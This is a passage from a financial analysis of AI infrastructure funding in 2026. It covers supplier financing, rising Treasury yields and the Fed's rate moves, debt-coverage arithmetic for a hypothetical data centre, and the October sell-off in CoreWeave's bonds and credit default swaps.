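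Vamvakidis and Wu describe a similar chain for debt. If a company that received funding ran into trouble, its suppliers' revenue forecasts would fall and their stakes in it would lose value, which would weaken the debt in these deals. Lending to several companies in the chain would do little to spread the risk, as with projects that share OpenAI as a tenant.

One defence of supplier financing is that it is common in many industries. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft manufacturers have long helped airlines pay for planes. The supplier understands the equipment better than a bank does and can resell it if the buyer defaults. Supplier financing can also help a young AI company that has plenty of demand but may have too short a credit history to borrow cheaply. If the supplier takes shares instead of lending, it bears losses before lenders do and cannot demand repayment by a set date.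 On this view, the money buys real equipment, and its source matters little if the AI company's users eventually pay for that equipment.

That argument holds for any deal where outside customers provide most of the buyer's income, and OpenAI's fast-growing revenue shows that such customers exist. It fails if the buyer can pay only by raising more money from suppliers and lenders, as happened to many of the telecom companies that Lucent financed. The IMF's figures also weaken two parts of the argument. Debt made up more than two-thirds of the funding, so most of the money must be repaid by a set date. And a carmaker's lending arm spreads its risk over huge numbers of buyers, whereas these 14 deals average $100 billion each in purchase commitments.

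## How rising interest rates affect AI borrowers

Most of the 2026 rise in interest rates had already happened when Dalio spoke in Singapore. The yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds climbed from about 4% in late February to more than 5.3% in early October, then fell to around 5% by the start of December. New loans therefore cost AI companies more than they had in late February. How much that hurts a company depends on how much it still has to borrow and on the terms of its existing debt.

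### Treasury yields and the Fed's policy rate

The Federal Reserve sets a target range for the rate at which American banks lend to each other overnight, and interest rates on floating-rate loans follow it closely. Rates on new fixed-rate bonds follow Treasury yields instead.

The Federal Reserve held its policy rate at 3.5–3.75% in January (Federal Reserve, 2026). The rate was unchanged in July, when three of the twelve voters dissented in favour of a rise (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Fed raised the range to 3.75–4% on 16 September (Federal Reserve, *FOMC Statement*, 2026) and held it there in October. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) reported that by 1 December markets fully expected another quarter-point rise on 9 December.

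The ten-year yield moved much further. The auction yields below come from the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2026) for February and May. YCharts' *10 Year Treasury Rate* (2026) gives the Fed's figure for 23 February, a few days before the war with Iran began. EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026) gives the official yields for the ends of September and October. Duprey gives the yields for 8 October and a month earlier, and Morningstar gives the last yield below.

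| Date in 2026 | Fed policy rate | Ten-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February (auction) | 3.5–3.75% | 4.18% |
| 23 February | 3.5–3.75% | 4.03% |
| 12 May (auction) | 3.5–3.75% | 4.47% |
| Early September | 3.5–3.75% | 4.80% |
| 30 September | 3.75–4% | 5.29% |
| 8 October | 3.75–4% | 5.22% |
| 30 October | 3.75–4% | 4.94% |
| 1 December | 3.75–4% | 4.98% |

From 23 February to 30 September, the ten-year Treasury yield rose 1.26 percentage points, about five times as much as the policy rate. On 6 October it was above 5.3%, its highest level since 2002, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). On the Singapore panel the next day, Dalio predicted pressure for rates to rise much further. The yield instead fell by about 0.3 points over the following eight weeks, but that is too short a period to prove him wrong. Strong jobs data and a rebound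 in shares pushed it back above 5% on 1 December, according to Liezel Once's *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%* (2026).

Investors expected the Fed to raise rates several more times. The two-year Treasury yield, which mostly reflects the policy rate investors expect over the next two years, was 4.77% on 1 December, about 0.9 percentage points above the middle of the Fed's target range.

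A ten-year yield of 5% is high by recent standards but below the long-run average of 5.82%, according to YCharts. Vamvakidis and Wu suggest that government yields may be returning to their levels before the 2008 crisis. A company that plans to borrow at 5% or 6% now and refinance at a lower rate later may be counting on a return to rates that were unusually low.

### Why yields rose

In September, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh gave reporters three reasons for higher borrowing costs: a stronger economy, the war with Iran, and borrowing by the hyperscalers. He said the list was incomplete (Roytburg, 2026, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*).

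The timing of the rise in yields is consistent with the war being a cause. At the June policy meeting, the official who manages the Federal Reserve's market operations said the ten-year yield had risen about half a percentage point since the war began. The war made oil and refined fuels more expensive, which added to inflation. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer most Fed officials still expected inflation to fall over the rest of the year as the effects of tariffs and energy prices faded. Inflation was 3.6% in the year to September, against a target of 2%.

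Treasury yields rose by 25 to 30 basis points between the Federal Reserve's June and July meetings. The Fed's minutes attribute the increase to real interest rates, meaning yields minus the inflation investors expect. Long-term inflation expectations hardly changed, so fear of lasting inflation does not fully explain the rise. It fits stronger growth, a stricter central bank or heavier borrowing better than it fits an oil shock.

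Warsh left out the federal deficit, which Roytburg says is the explanation most bond investors give. Warsh considers fiscal policy a matter for Congress and avoids commenting on it. Ma (2026) reports in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd* that the deficit was heading for $2 trillion in the fiscal year, on top of $40 trillion of existing debt. Higher yields increase the deficit. One extra percentage point on $40 trillion would eventually cost the government $400 billion a year, as new bonds replace maturing ones, and the Treasury would have to borrow that too.

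The same Fed official also pointed out in June that price-sensitive private investors have partly replaced foreign central banks and other official holders, who used to buy Treasuries with little regard to price. The government therefore has to offer higher yields than before to sell the same quantity of bonds.

### How much AI borrowing adds

National Mortgage News' *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026) reported that by August many investors and analysts agreed AI borrowing was playing a growing part in the rise in Treasury yields. When a technology company sells $25 billion of bonds, some buyers pay by selling Treasuries or buying fewer of them, and the government must offer a higher yield to attract others. Economists call this crowding out, though they used to worry that government borrowing would crowd out companies.

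Ed Yardeni, a Wall Street veteran, noted in August that American companies had sold about $1.7 trillion of investment-grade bonds by the end of July, 27% more than a year earlier. He argued that so much supply would normally widen credit spreads, but demand for AI bonds was so strong that spreads had barely moved and Treasury yields had risen instead. He also pointed out that private foreign investors had bought more American corporate bonds than Treasuries over the past year.

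His premise about spreads was already out of date. According to Mark (2026), in *AI borrowing is getting so big it's pushing Treasury yields higher*, technology companies' spreads had reached 89 basis points by then, wider than those of the investment-grade market as a whole, and Amazon had paid about 120 basis points on a $25 billion sale. MSCI, which compiles market indexes, draws the opposite conclusion from the wider spreads, that hyperscaler bonds should now compete less with Treasuries. Investors could treat the two as substitutes when hyperscaler bonds yielded almost as little as government bonds, but hyperscaler bonds now trade like ordinary corporate bonds.

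The only estimate of how much corporate borrowing has raised interest rates comes from Bank of America, which attributed roughly 0.3 percentage points of the ten-year yield to the whole surge in corporate bonds, including AI companies' bonds. Mark's headline summary wrongly attributes all of it to AI. The yield had risen by about 0.77 points between late February and early September, so corporate borrowing would account for about two-fifths of the rise, and AI for less. Nomura calculated that technology companies' borrowing equalled 25% of Treasury bond issuance, five times the previous year's share, which makes an effect on yields plausible but doesn't show its size.

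PIMCO considers AI's role in the rise overstated and attributes most of the rise to Iran and to a reassessment of how willing Warsh is to raise rates. European markets give this view some support. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026) attributed a rise in European yields in late November partly to oil, and British ten-year bonds yielded 5.195%, more than American ones, even though few AI companies borrow much in sterling. This evidence is not conclusive, because bond markets influence each other, but AI borrowing probably explains at most a few tenths of a percentage point of the rise.

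AI spending also affects interest rates through inflation. At the October meeting, many Fed officials said that demand from the buildout was straining supply and raising the prices of consumer technology. Several thought the pressure was spreading to other industries, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*. Almost all the officials expected further rate rises. Torsten Slok estimated that AI investment had provided about 65% of American growth over three quarters, though he acknowledged that the figure would be smaller after subtracting imported equipment.

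If the boom ended, part of the rise in rates would reverse because companies would issue fewer bonds and inflation would probably ease. The deficit would remain and likely grow as tax revenue fell.

### Four channels from rates to AI companies

Higher rates make new borrowing, floating-rate loans and refinancing more expensive for AI companies, and reduce the present value of their future profits. The table shows how exposed some of their debts are to rate increases.

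| Debt | Interest | Repayment | When higher rates raise the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's $58.75 billion of notes | Fixed | On each note's maturity date | Only when Meta replaces a note |
| Hyperion's $27.3 billion of bonds | Fixed | By about 2049 | Not before then |
| CoreWeave's March chip loan, up to $8.5 billion | Floating or fixed, as lenders chose | In instalments to March 2032 | At once on the floating part |
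| CoreWeave's August chip loan, up to $2.6 billion | Floating | Within five years | At once |
| CoreWeave's $2.75 billion of notes | Fixed at 9.75% | All in 2031 | In 2031 |
| Developers' construction loans | Usually floating | In full, soon after completion | At once, and again on completion |
| Data-centre asset-backed securities | Usually fixed | Expected refinancing after five to seven years | On refinancing |

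Rising rates make new debt more expensive for every company that still borrows to build. In August, Alphabet's 30-year bonds paid 6.4% and a bond for one of Meta's data centres paid more than 7.5%, according to Mark. By early October, some riskier data-centre companies were paying over 9%, The Straits Times reported. Amazon sold about $99 billion of bonds in 2026. One extra percentage point on all of them would cost it roughly $1 billion a year, or 0.7% of its 2025 operating cash flow. CoreWeave's three chip-backed loans of 2026 total $14.2 billion when fully drawn. One extra point on those would cost it $142 million a year, about 5% of its operating cash flow at the latest quarterly rate.

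When interest rates rise, companies with floating-rate loans pay more on debt they already have. This matters most to neoclouds, to developers during construction, and to companies that borrow from private credit funds, which mostly lend at floating rates. With SOFR close to the Fed's range, CoreWeave's August loan costs about 9.4%. But floating rates follow the policy rate, which had risen by only a quarter-point by early December, adding just $2.5 million a year to the interest on $1 billion of floating-rate debt outstanding since January. If the Fed raises rates as far as the two-year yield implies, the extra cost will be several times larger. Borrowers can protect themselves with an interest-rate swap, a contract in which a bank takes over the floating payments in return for fixed ones, and lenders often require one.

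Refinancing raises interest costs most for companies that borrowed when rates were very low. Oracle sold five-year notes at 1.65% in March 2021, and in 2026 any company with its credit rating would have paid three or four times that rate to replace them. The hyperscalers face little of this risk because most of their AI debt is new and long-term. CoreWeave repays its chip loans in instalments, so they should leave nothing to refinance. But replacing its 2031 notes could be expensive, since investors were demanding a 17.9% yield to hold them in late November. Developers face refinancing first, because their construction loans fall due when the buildings are finished, often in 2027 or 2028 for projects begun in 2025 and 2026.

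Finally, rising interest rates affect even companies with no debt, because investors discount future profits. They calculate what sum today would grow into a given profit at the return they require. At a required return of r, a profit of $100 due in t years is worth 100/(1 + r)ᵗ today. If r rises from 8% to 9%, the present value of a profit due in two years falls by less than 2%, from $85.73 to $84.17, while that of a profit due in ten years falls by almost 9%, from $46.32 to $42.24. Companies whose profits lie far in the future therefore suffer most, above all AI developers such as OpenAI, which pay for their computing largely by selling shares. Alphabet and Oracle also sold shares in 2026, so a lower share price makes their buildout more expensive too.

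This channel takes effect immediately, whereas refinancing takes years, but the size of the effect depends on why rates rose. If yields rise because the economy is growing faster, investors will also expect higher profits, which can cancel the loss. There is no such offset when yields rise because of deficits or oil prices.

### A $10 billion data centre at 6% and 8%

A developer borrows $7 billion toward a data centre that costs $10 billion. It repays the loan in equal yearly instalments over 15 years, and the centre brings in $0.95 billion of cash a year after running costs. For a loan L at interest rate r over n years, the yearly payment is

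payment = L × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

At 6%, the payment is about $0.72 billion and the debt service coverage ratio is 0.95/0.72, or 1.32. At 8%, the payment rises to about $0.82 billion and the ratio falls to 1.16. If the lender requires a ratio of at least 1.3, the payment can be no more than 0.95/1.3, or $0.73 billion, which at 8% supports a loan of only about $6.3 billion.

| Interest rate | Yearly payment on $7 billion | Coverage ratio | Largest loan at a ratio of 1.3 | Left for the owner to fund |
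|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $0.72 billion | 1.32 | $7.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 7% | $0.77 billion | 1.24 | $6.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 8% | $0.82 billion | 1.16 | $6.3 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 9% | $0.87 billion | 1.09 | $5.9 billion | $4.1 billion |

The developer could still pay its instalments at 8%, or even at 10%. But a $7 billion loan fails the lender's test at about 6.2%, so above that rate the developer could no longer borrow the full amount. Higher rates can therefore stop a project at levels well below those that would bankrupt it.

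If the developer fixed its rate at 6% for the whole 15 years, higher rates don't change its payments. If it planned to refinance a $7 billion construction loan on completion, it now has to find about $0.7 billion elsewhere. It could use its own cash, sell part of the building, or borrow the difference from a private credit fund at a higher rate. Some lenders would also accept a lower ratio for a strong tenant. CoreWeave's March loan, with Meta reportedly as the customer, requires a ratio of only 1.15 once repayments begin, although lenders usually want a higher ratio when deciding how much to lend.

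A developer that hasn't already signed a 15-year lease could also charge more rent. Raising its yearly income by 12%, to $1.06 billion, would restore the ratio to 1.3 on the full $7 billion at 8%. While computing capacity is scarce, a tenant with plenty of cash may well agree to pay more, in which case the hyperscalers would cover their landlords' higher interest costs.

The owner's return also falls. At 6%, the owner puts in $3 billion and keeps about $0.23 billion a year after the loan payment, or 7.6% of its stake. At 8%, with the smaller loan, it puts in $3.7 billion and keeps $0.22 billion, or 5.9%. It also owns the building free of debt after 15 years, but an investor who could earn 5% on Treasuries might not think that is worth the risk.

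Income matters at least as much as the interest rate. If the centre's income fell 12% and the loan stayed at 6%, the ratio would drop to 1.16, the same as after a two-point rise in the interest rate. By the same formula, the 0.3 points that Bank of America attributes to corporate borrowing would add only $14 million to the yearly payment. Weak demand could hurt such a project far more than any change in Treasury yields in 2026.

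### Whether dearer debt stops the building

In *Bublina dozrává, finanční podmínky se zpřísňují* ("The bubble is ripening, financial conditions are tightening"), Timur Barotov (2026), an analyst at the Czech broker BH Securities, described how tighter credit could end the boom. According to Barotov, a shortage of capital would first cut investment in data centres, then demand for chips, and finally the profits that investors expect from technology companies. Share prices, which depend on those expected profits, would then fall, making new capital even scarcer.

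Some doubt that higher rates will do much to slow AI borrowing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called AI companies' borrowing "almost yield-agnostic", because they expect such high returns that they hardly care what interest they pay. A company that expects a data centre to earn 15% a year will build it whether it borrows at 5% or 7%. Competition adds to the pressure to build. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, also thinks the Fed has little influence over AI demand and could offset it only by pushing households and small businesses close to recession.

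This describes Microsoft or Alphabet well. For other borrowers it leaves out the lender, who earns 7% if the project succeeds and has no share in the 15%. A lender who doubts the project may refuse to lend at any rate. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss showed in 1981 that this can be sensible, because the borrowers most willing to pay a very high rate tend to be the least likely to repay. A lender may therefore see a "yield-agnostic" borrower as a greater risk.

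AI borrowers can't use expected returns to pay interest until the cash arrives. In October, Dalio said that "companies can report earnings while continuing to invest without getting cash back" and called the result an evolving liquidity problem. Oracle's finance chief would not commit to a date for positive free cash flow, according to Duprey.

The hyperscalers could keep building at a high rate without borrowing. Subtracting Invesco's forecast 2027 shortfall of $200 billion from the $870 billion of investment in PIMCO's consensus leaves around $670 billion that they could pay for themselves, almost as much as in 2026. This rough estimate leaves nothing for dividends, but it suggests that losing all credit would stop hyperscaler investment from growing without reducing it much. Neoclouds and independent developers have no such reserve, and many of their unfinished projects would stop.

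Experience since 2022 is also evidence against a quick end to the buildout. The Fed raised its policy rate from near zero to 5.25–5.5% between March 2022 and July 2023, and the ten-year Treasury yield rose from about 1.5% to almost 5%, a much larger rise than in 2026. Share prices fell in response, with the Nasdaq index losing a third of its value in 2022, but investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft paused at most. They invested roughly $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, then well over $200 billion in 2024, when the policy rate stayed above 5% until September.

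However, these companies were paying for their investment out of profits at the time, so the episode is weak evidence of how a boom that relies on lenders would react. The telecom boom, which did rely on lenders, is a closer comparison. The Fed raised its rate by only 1.75 points between June 1999 and May 2000, the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, and telecom investment collapsed over the next two years. Overcapacity would probably have ended that boom anyway, but it shows that such a boom can end without a large rise in rates.

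Barotov added that how fast yields rise may matter more than how high they are, because a sudden change can cause trouble in credit markets while the economy is still healthy. He thought the real warning sign would be AI companies having to scale back or postpone their bond and share sales. At the end of September he saw no sign of this, since CoreWeave was still raising billions.

### If the building slows

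If hyperscaler investment stalled at $670 billion in 2027, suppliers would sell about as much as the year before, but 23% less than the $870 billion forecast implied. Investors who had paid for growth would reassess the suppliers' shares.

Two things could soften this. Chips are scarce, so when a neocloud cancels an order, the chipmaker may deliver to the next customer in the queue. The first cancellations might therefore not reduce chip sales, which would drop only after the queue was gone. Nvidia also had $21.3 billion of free cash flow in its latest quarter, by Duprey's figures, and could use it to keep customers building. That would delay a downturn but leave Nvidia with more to lose if one came.

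Share prices don't have to fall when interest rates rise. If higher yields reduce the price investors pay per dollar of profit by 10%, but expected profits grow by 15%, the share price still rises 3.5%. Something similar happened in the spring, when the ten-year yield rose by around 20 basis points between the Fed's April and June meetings and the S&P 500 gained nearly 6%, largely because investors expected higher earnings. But those earnings depend partly on the AI buildout itself, so they would support share prices less if higher rates slowed the buildout.

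A fall in share prices would limit companies' access to capital more than it would have a year or two ago, because they have begun to sell shares to pay for data centres. Oracle would have had to issue 43% more shares to raise the same $20 billion if its share price had been 30% lower. Alphabet has already suspended its share buybacks, so it can't free up more cash that way. Private companies are even more exposed. OpenAI, for example, has no large, profitable business to fall back on if investors decide it is worth less, and its landlords and suppliers are counting on its next round of funding.

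The Fed could interrupt the process by cutting rates, and it has a strong reason to, because much of the economy's growth comes from AI. Axios, quoted in Political Wire's *AI Investment Wobbles Inform Monetary Policy Decisions* (2026), argued in late November that "recent wobbles in stock and corporate debt markets" already mattered for monetary policy. 樊 reported that many of the officials who supported holding rates in October wanted more information first, including on whether AI demand would last and how financing conditions would change. But with inflation at 3.6%, the Fed would struggle to repeat the deep cuts of 2001, and Vamvakidis and Wu warn that policymakers in general have much less room to respond to a shock than they used to.

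Lower Treasury yields would also do little to help the weakest borrowers. If the yield falls by one percentage point while lenders worried about AI raise a neocloud's spread by three, the neocloud's borrowing rate rises by two points.

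## The October 2026 fall in AI bond prices

AI bonds fell sharply in the days after Dalio spoke in Singapore. CoreWeave bonds sold in June at a yield of 9.675% were yielding about 15% in the week to 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Bonds for data centres that Meta and Microsoft will rent also lost value. Lenders had begun to worry before Dalio gave his warning, so the timing makes it look more significant than it was.

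### Signs of trouble before October

Lenders were still eager in June, when the developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of high-yield bonds at 7% for a data centre that CoreWeave leases. Similar debt had cost 10% the previous November, according to Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*.

By late September, much of that improvement had gone. Wallstreetcn reported on 24 September that bonds for a CoreWeave data centre carried a 9.25% coupon, 2.7 percentage points more than comparable debt. The same month, Campbell's *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours* described trouble with a deal linked to the trading firm Jane Street.

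Investors were also buying more credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a named borrower defaults. The buyer pays a yearly premium, which traders quote in basis points of the sum insured. At 108 basis points, insuring $10 million of debt costs $108,000 a year.

Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading* cites Morgan Stanley figures for swaps on Oracle, SpaceX, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Broadcom and Nvidia. Average weekly trading in these swaps rose from less than $2 billion in July to more than $9 billion in September, before the Singapore panel.

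### From 7 to 16 October

Tech & Money Press's note on Reuters' *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout* (2026) put CoreWeave's shares at about $91.70 on 6 October, the day before Dalio spoke. Chip shares began a run of daily losses on 7 October. MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) reported that a five-year swap on CoreWeave cost 881 basis points by Monday 12 October, up from 547 at the end of June.

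Investors sold CoreWeave's bonds most heavily on 13 and 14 October. On the 14th, the bonds it had issued in April traded at 81 cents on the dollar and yielded more than 15%, and its shares fell 15.5%. The next day the swap neared 1,100 basis points. The shares fell as low as $59.51 but closed at $69.69, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that CoreWeave did not need Nvidia's money. One CoreWeave bond briefly yielded more than 16% that week, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026).

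The data-centre companies AirTrunk and Firmus and the SoftBank-backed developer SB Energy also paused or withdrew planned share listings in the week to 15 October, according to Mark (2026), *Data-center listings pulled and bonds dumped as AI stocks sell off*.

The reports disagree about what set off the selling. In *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, Phillips and Peck (2026) found the immediate cause of the 14 October fall "tough to pinpoint" but thought interest rates might have contributed. An unexpectedly high inflation figure that morning briefly pushed the ten-year Treasury yield above 5.30%, and sudden jumps in government yields often lead investors to sell corporate bonds too.

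The *Financial Times*, as summarised by Wallstreetcn, put more weight on demand for AI. OpenAI had postponed its share listing to 2027 and disclosed annualised revenue far below expectations, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth had slowed. The research firm Gartner added to the pessimism that week by forecasting that 80% of neoclouds would stop operating independently by 2030. That figure could include takeovers, in which lenders would not necessarily lose money.

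Investors also had a lot of new debt to absorb. Chinese headlines on 8 and 9 October described huge bond sales by SpaceX, Broadcom and Oracle, and a fall in SpaceX's bonds over a $40 billion borrowing plan. The headlines appear beside 李's article *AI债务风险引发对冲潮* ("AI debt risk sets off a wave of hedging").

None of these accounts names Dalio's remarks as a cause. Chip shares started to fall on the day he spoke, but he had been giving similar warnings for a year, while the news about inflation and OpenAI was new.

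### How a 15% yield becomes a price of 80 cents

The June bonds mature in 2032, so in mid-October they had just under six years left. If their coupon equals the yield at which CoreWeave sold them, the company pays $9.675 a year on each $100 of bonds, half every six months, and repays the $100 at maturity.

A buyer who wants 15% a year, or 7.5% every six months, discounts each payment at that rate. The bond has 5¾ years left, or 11.5 half-years, so the $100 repaid at the end is worth 100/1.075^11.5 today, which is about $43.50. The remaining interest payments are worth about $36.40 in total, so the bond's price is about $80.

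A buyer who pays $80 earns $9.675 a year in interest, about 12% of the price. The rest of the return is the $20 gain at maturity.

Investors who bought in June and sold in October took the loss. CoreWeave's payments on these bonds are fixed, but the 15% yield is a rough guide to what it would pay on a new unsecured bond, about $150 million a year for every $1 billion borrowed. A company with bonds coming due soon would be in much more trouble. "You can't refinance it at 15%," David Royal, chief investment officer at Thrivent, told MarketWatch.

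### Government rates and credit spread

The yield rose by about 5.3 percentage points between June and mid-October. The table splits the increase, with the ten-year Treasury yield as the government rate.

| | CoreWeave's June bonds | Ten-year Treasury | Credit spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| At issue in June | 9.7% | About 4.5% | About 5.2 points |
| 14 October | About 15% | 5.2% | About 9.8 points |
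| Increase | 5.3 points | 0.7 points | 4.6 points |

Higher Treasury yields therefore account for about an eighth of the increase in the bonds' yield. If only Treasury yields had changed, the bonds would have yielded about 10.4% and cost 97 cents on the dollar. Higher Treasury yields lowered the price by about 3 cents, and the wider spread lowered it by about 17.

A ten-year Treasury bond is an imperfect comparison for a bond with less than six years left. Yields on shorter Treasuries may have risen more, since investors expected the Federal Reserve to keep raising its rate. But even if they had risen by 1.5 points, the spread would still explain more than 70% of the rise in the bond's yield. The swaps support this, because their premiums cover default risk and largely exclude the general level of interest rates. The premium on CoreWeave rose by about 5.5 points between the end of June and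 15 October, as much as the bond's yield.

Dalio expected rising rates to burst the bubble, but they directly caused little of the fall in the bonds of the worst-hit AI company. They could still have triggered the fall. A small rise in Treasury yields may convince investors that a weak company will struggle to refinance, and they may then demand a much larger spread. John Atkins of PitchBook described something like this to Phillips and Peck, who quote him on speculative debt that companies will have to refinance at "punishingly high rates".

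The following weeks were a rough test of that idea. The ten-year Treasury yield fell from 5.19% on 14 October to about 5% at the start of December. If Treasury yields had been the main worry, CoreWeave's bonds should have recovered somewhat. Instead, the yield on a CoreWeave bond due in 2031 reached 18% on 24–25 November, and its spread hit a record 13.14 points, according to *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026). Doubts about AI demand and about CoreWeave's own debts explain this better than interest rates do. Those doubts are closer to the danger that Temasek's Rohit Sipahimalani described on the day of Dalio's panel, a loss of faith in the AI story.

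### Which borrowers fell most

Investors marked down nearly all AI debt, but by very different amounts. The swap figures below come from Hedgeweek, 李 and MarketWatch, and the data-centre bond prices from Wallstreetcn.

| Borrower or project | Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Mid-October, about the 12th–20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Five-year swap | Lower | 101 basis points, a record |
| Meta | Five-year swap | Lower | 108 basis points, a record |
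| SpaceX | Five-year swap | 110 basis points (late June) | 226 basis points |
| Oracle | Five-year swap | 144 basis points (start of the year) | 322 basis points |
| CoreWeave | Five-year swap | 547 basis points (end of June) | About 1,090 basis points |
| Hyperion, for Meta | Bond price | Above 100 cents (early July) | About 92 cents |
| Oracle's Michigan campus | Bond price | 100 cents | 87 cents |
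| CoreWeave's June bonds | Bond price | About 100 cents (June) | About 80 cents |

Protection on CoreWeave's debt cost ten times as much as on Meta's, with Oracle in between, in keeping with its weaker finances. Investors therefore distinguished between borrowers, but the record premiums for Meta and Nvidia suggest that they didn't consider even the strongest companies completely safe.

High-yield bonds in general held up much better than CoreWeave's. Their average yield was 8.41% on 14 October, an 18-month high but little more than half of CoreWeave's, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). MarketWatch reported that their average spread over Treasuries was only 3.16 points. The exception was debt rated CCC, close to the bottom of the scale, whose spread had widened from 9.04 points in early May to 12.67. CoreWeave is rated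 in the higher B category, but Brian Therien, an analyst at Edward Jones, said its debt was trading more like CCC. Investors also bought Treasuries on 14 October, reversing that morning's jump in yields, evidently because some of those leaving risky AI debt preferred government bonds.

Data-centre bond prices are harder to interpret. Bonds for a site in Georgia that the developer QTS is building for Microsoft fell below 88 cents on the dollar, although Microsoft has the highest possible credit rating. Bonds for two sites by the developer Hut 8, one of them for Nvidia, held up better, at about 94 and 92 cents.

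Part of the difference may come from maturity rather than project risk, because long bonds lose more when yields rise. If yields go from 6% to 7%, a five-year bond with a 6% coupon falls to about 96 cents on the dollar and a 20-year one to about 89.

Investors may also have worried about whether developers could finish the data centres. Ludovic Subran, chief investment officer at Allianz, said the market had underpriced this risk, and pointed to the effect of power and construction delays on credit spreads. Tom Murphy of the asset manager Columbia Threadneedle said local opposition to new data centres had made those already running more valuable.

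Rising government bond yields explain much more of the fall in Hyperion's bonds than in CoreWeave's. On the repayment schedule in the earlier example, with 20 equal yearly payments once the rent begins, each extra percentage point of yield lowers the price by about 9%. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by roughly 0.5 to 0.6 points between early July and mid-October, enough to lower the price of Hyperion's bonds by about 5 cents on the dollar, which is probably more than half of their fall.

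Dalio's emphasis on rates therefore applies more to Hyperion's bonds than to CoreWeave's, which fell mostly because of the spread. But the Hyperion vehicle does not need to refinance for more than 20 years, so the fall in price hurts its bondholders without threatening the project. CoreWeave, by contrast, must keep raising money.

### What a swap price says about default

Traders often convert a swap premium into a probability of default. If s is the yearly premium and R is the share of their money that bondholders would recover, then

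probability of default within five years ≈ 1 − e^(−5s/(1 − R))

At the usual assumed recovery rate (R) of 40%, CoreWeave's 1,090 basis points imply a 60% chance of default within five years. If bondholders would recover only 20%, the same premium implies a 49% chance. The recovery rate matters a great deal for CoreWeave because the company has pledged many of its chips to other lenders. According to 李, Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence told the *Financial Times* that above 1,000 basis points, a swap's price depends more on the expected recovery than on the chance of default.

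The formula gives Meta a 9% chance of default within five years, but these percentages aren't forecasts. Historically, well under 1% of companies with a similar rating have defaulted that quickly. Most of Meta's premium must therefore compensate sellers of protection for the timing of a loss, which would probably come in a general slump, when their other investments were also doing badly. Nolan also sees a "complexity premium", because AI companies finance one another in ways that are hard to untangle.

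Many buyers of swaps do not particularly expect the company to default. According to 李, managers of share funds use them to protect against a fall in technology stocks, because options that offer the same protection become expensive when share prices are volatile. A bank that has lent to an Oracle data centre might buy protection on Oracle to reduce its risk. Investors who worry about OpenAI, which has mostly raised money by selling shares, buy protection on companies that depend on it, such as Oracle. Oracle's premium therefore partly reflects doubts about OpenAI.

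The jump in trading also doesn't show how much new protection investors hold, because every swap has a seller as well as a buyer and the $9 billion a week includes trades that cancel older ones. That total averages about $260 million per company per day across seven companies and five trading days. A few large funds can move prices in a market of that size, and Nolan noted that premiums often swung widely within a day. The premiums are still useful for comparing borrowers, since the tenfold gap between Meta and CoreWeave is far too large for thin trading to explain.

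Credit default swaps, which insure against default, had become so expensive for CoreWeave's debt that sellers wanted much of the money upfront. Hedgeweek reported that insuring $10 million of the debt cost $1.82 million upfront plus $125,000 a quarter. A buyer who held the swap for five years without a default would pay $4.32 million. If CoreWeave defaulted after one year and bondholders recovered 40%, the buyer would have paid $2.32 million and would receive $6 million.

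As of 15 October, none of the companies whose swaps had risen had defaulted or signalled that it might, according to Reuters' *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026).

### From late October to early December

CoreWeave's shares rebounded on 15 October, but its bonds fell again on 22 October as a Korean neocloud's share listing went badly (Burns, 2026, *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*). Analysts thought CoreWeave could still raise money in other ways. On the morning of 10 November, hours before the company reported its results, its 2032 bonds yielded more than 16% (Seyfferth, 2026, *CoreWeave-Anleihe rentiert mit mehr als 16 Prozent*).

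CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, and its contracted future revenue reached $132.5 billion, up from $104 billion in June. But its operating income of $207 million covered only about a quarter of its $846 million interest cost, and it lost $709 million overall. Its debt grew from $35.6 billion to about $46.9 billion in three months. Dina (2026) reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that finance chief Nitin Agrawal did not intend to sell more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 "at current yields".

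That decision is the clearest case so far of expensive debt driving an AI company out of a market. CoreWeave still raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $37 billion and $39 billion. It expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the next three months from customers, who were in effect taking over some of the lending. It was also preparing another loan against a customer contract.

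CoreWeave had also set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares. Selling all of them would have raised about $3.2 billion at the 6 October share price, but $1.5 billion at the 25 November closing price of $42.57.

The bonds kept falling for two weeks after the results, so investors evidently still doubted that CoreWeave could pay its debts, despite its strong sales. One bond due in 2031 fell to a record low of 76.6 cents on the dollar on 24 November, according to Ehsan, and the company's credit default swaps implied a more than 70% chance of default within five years.

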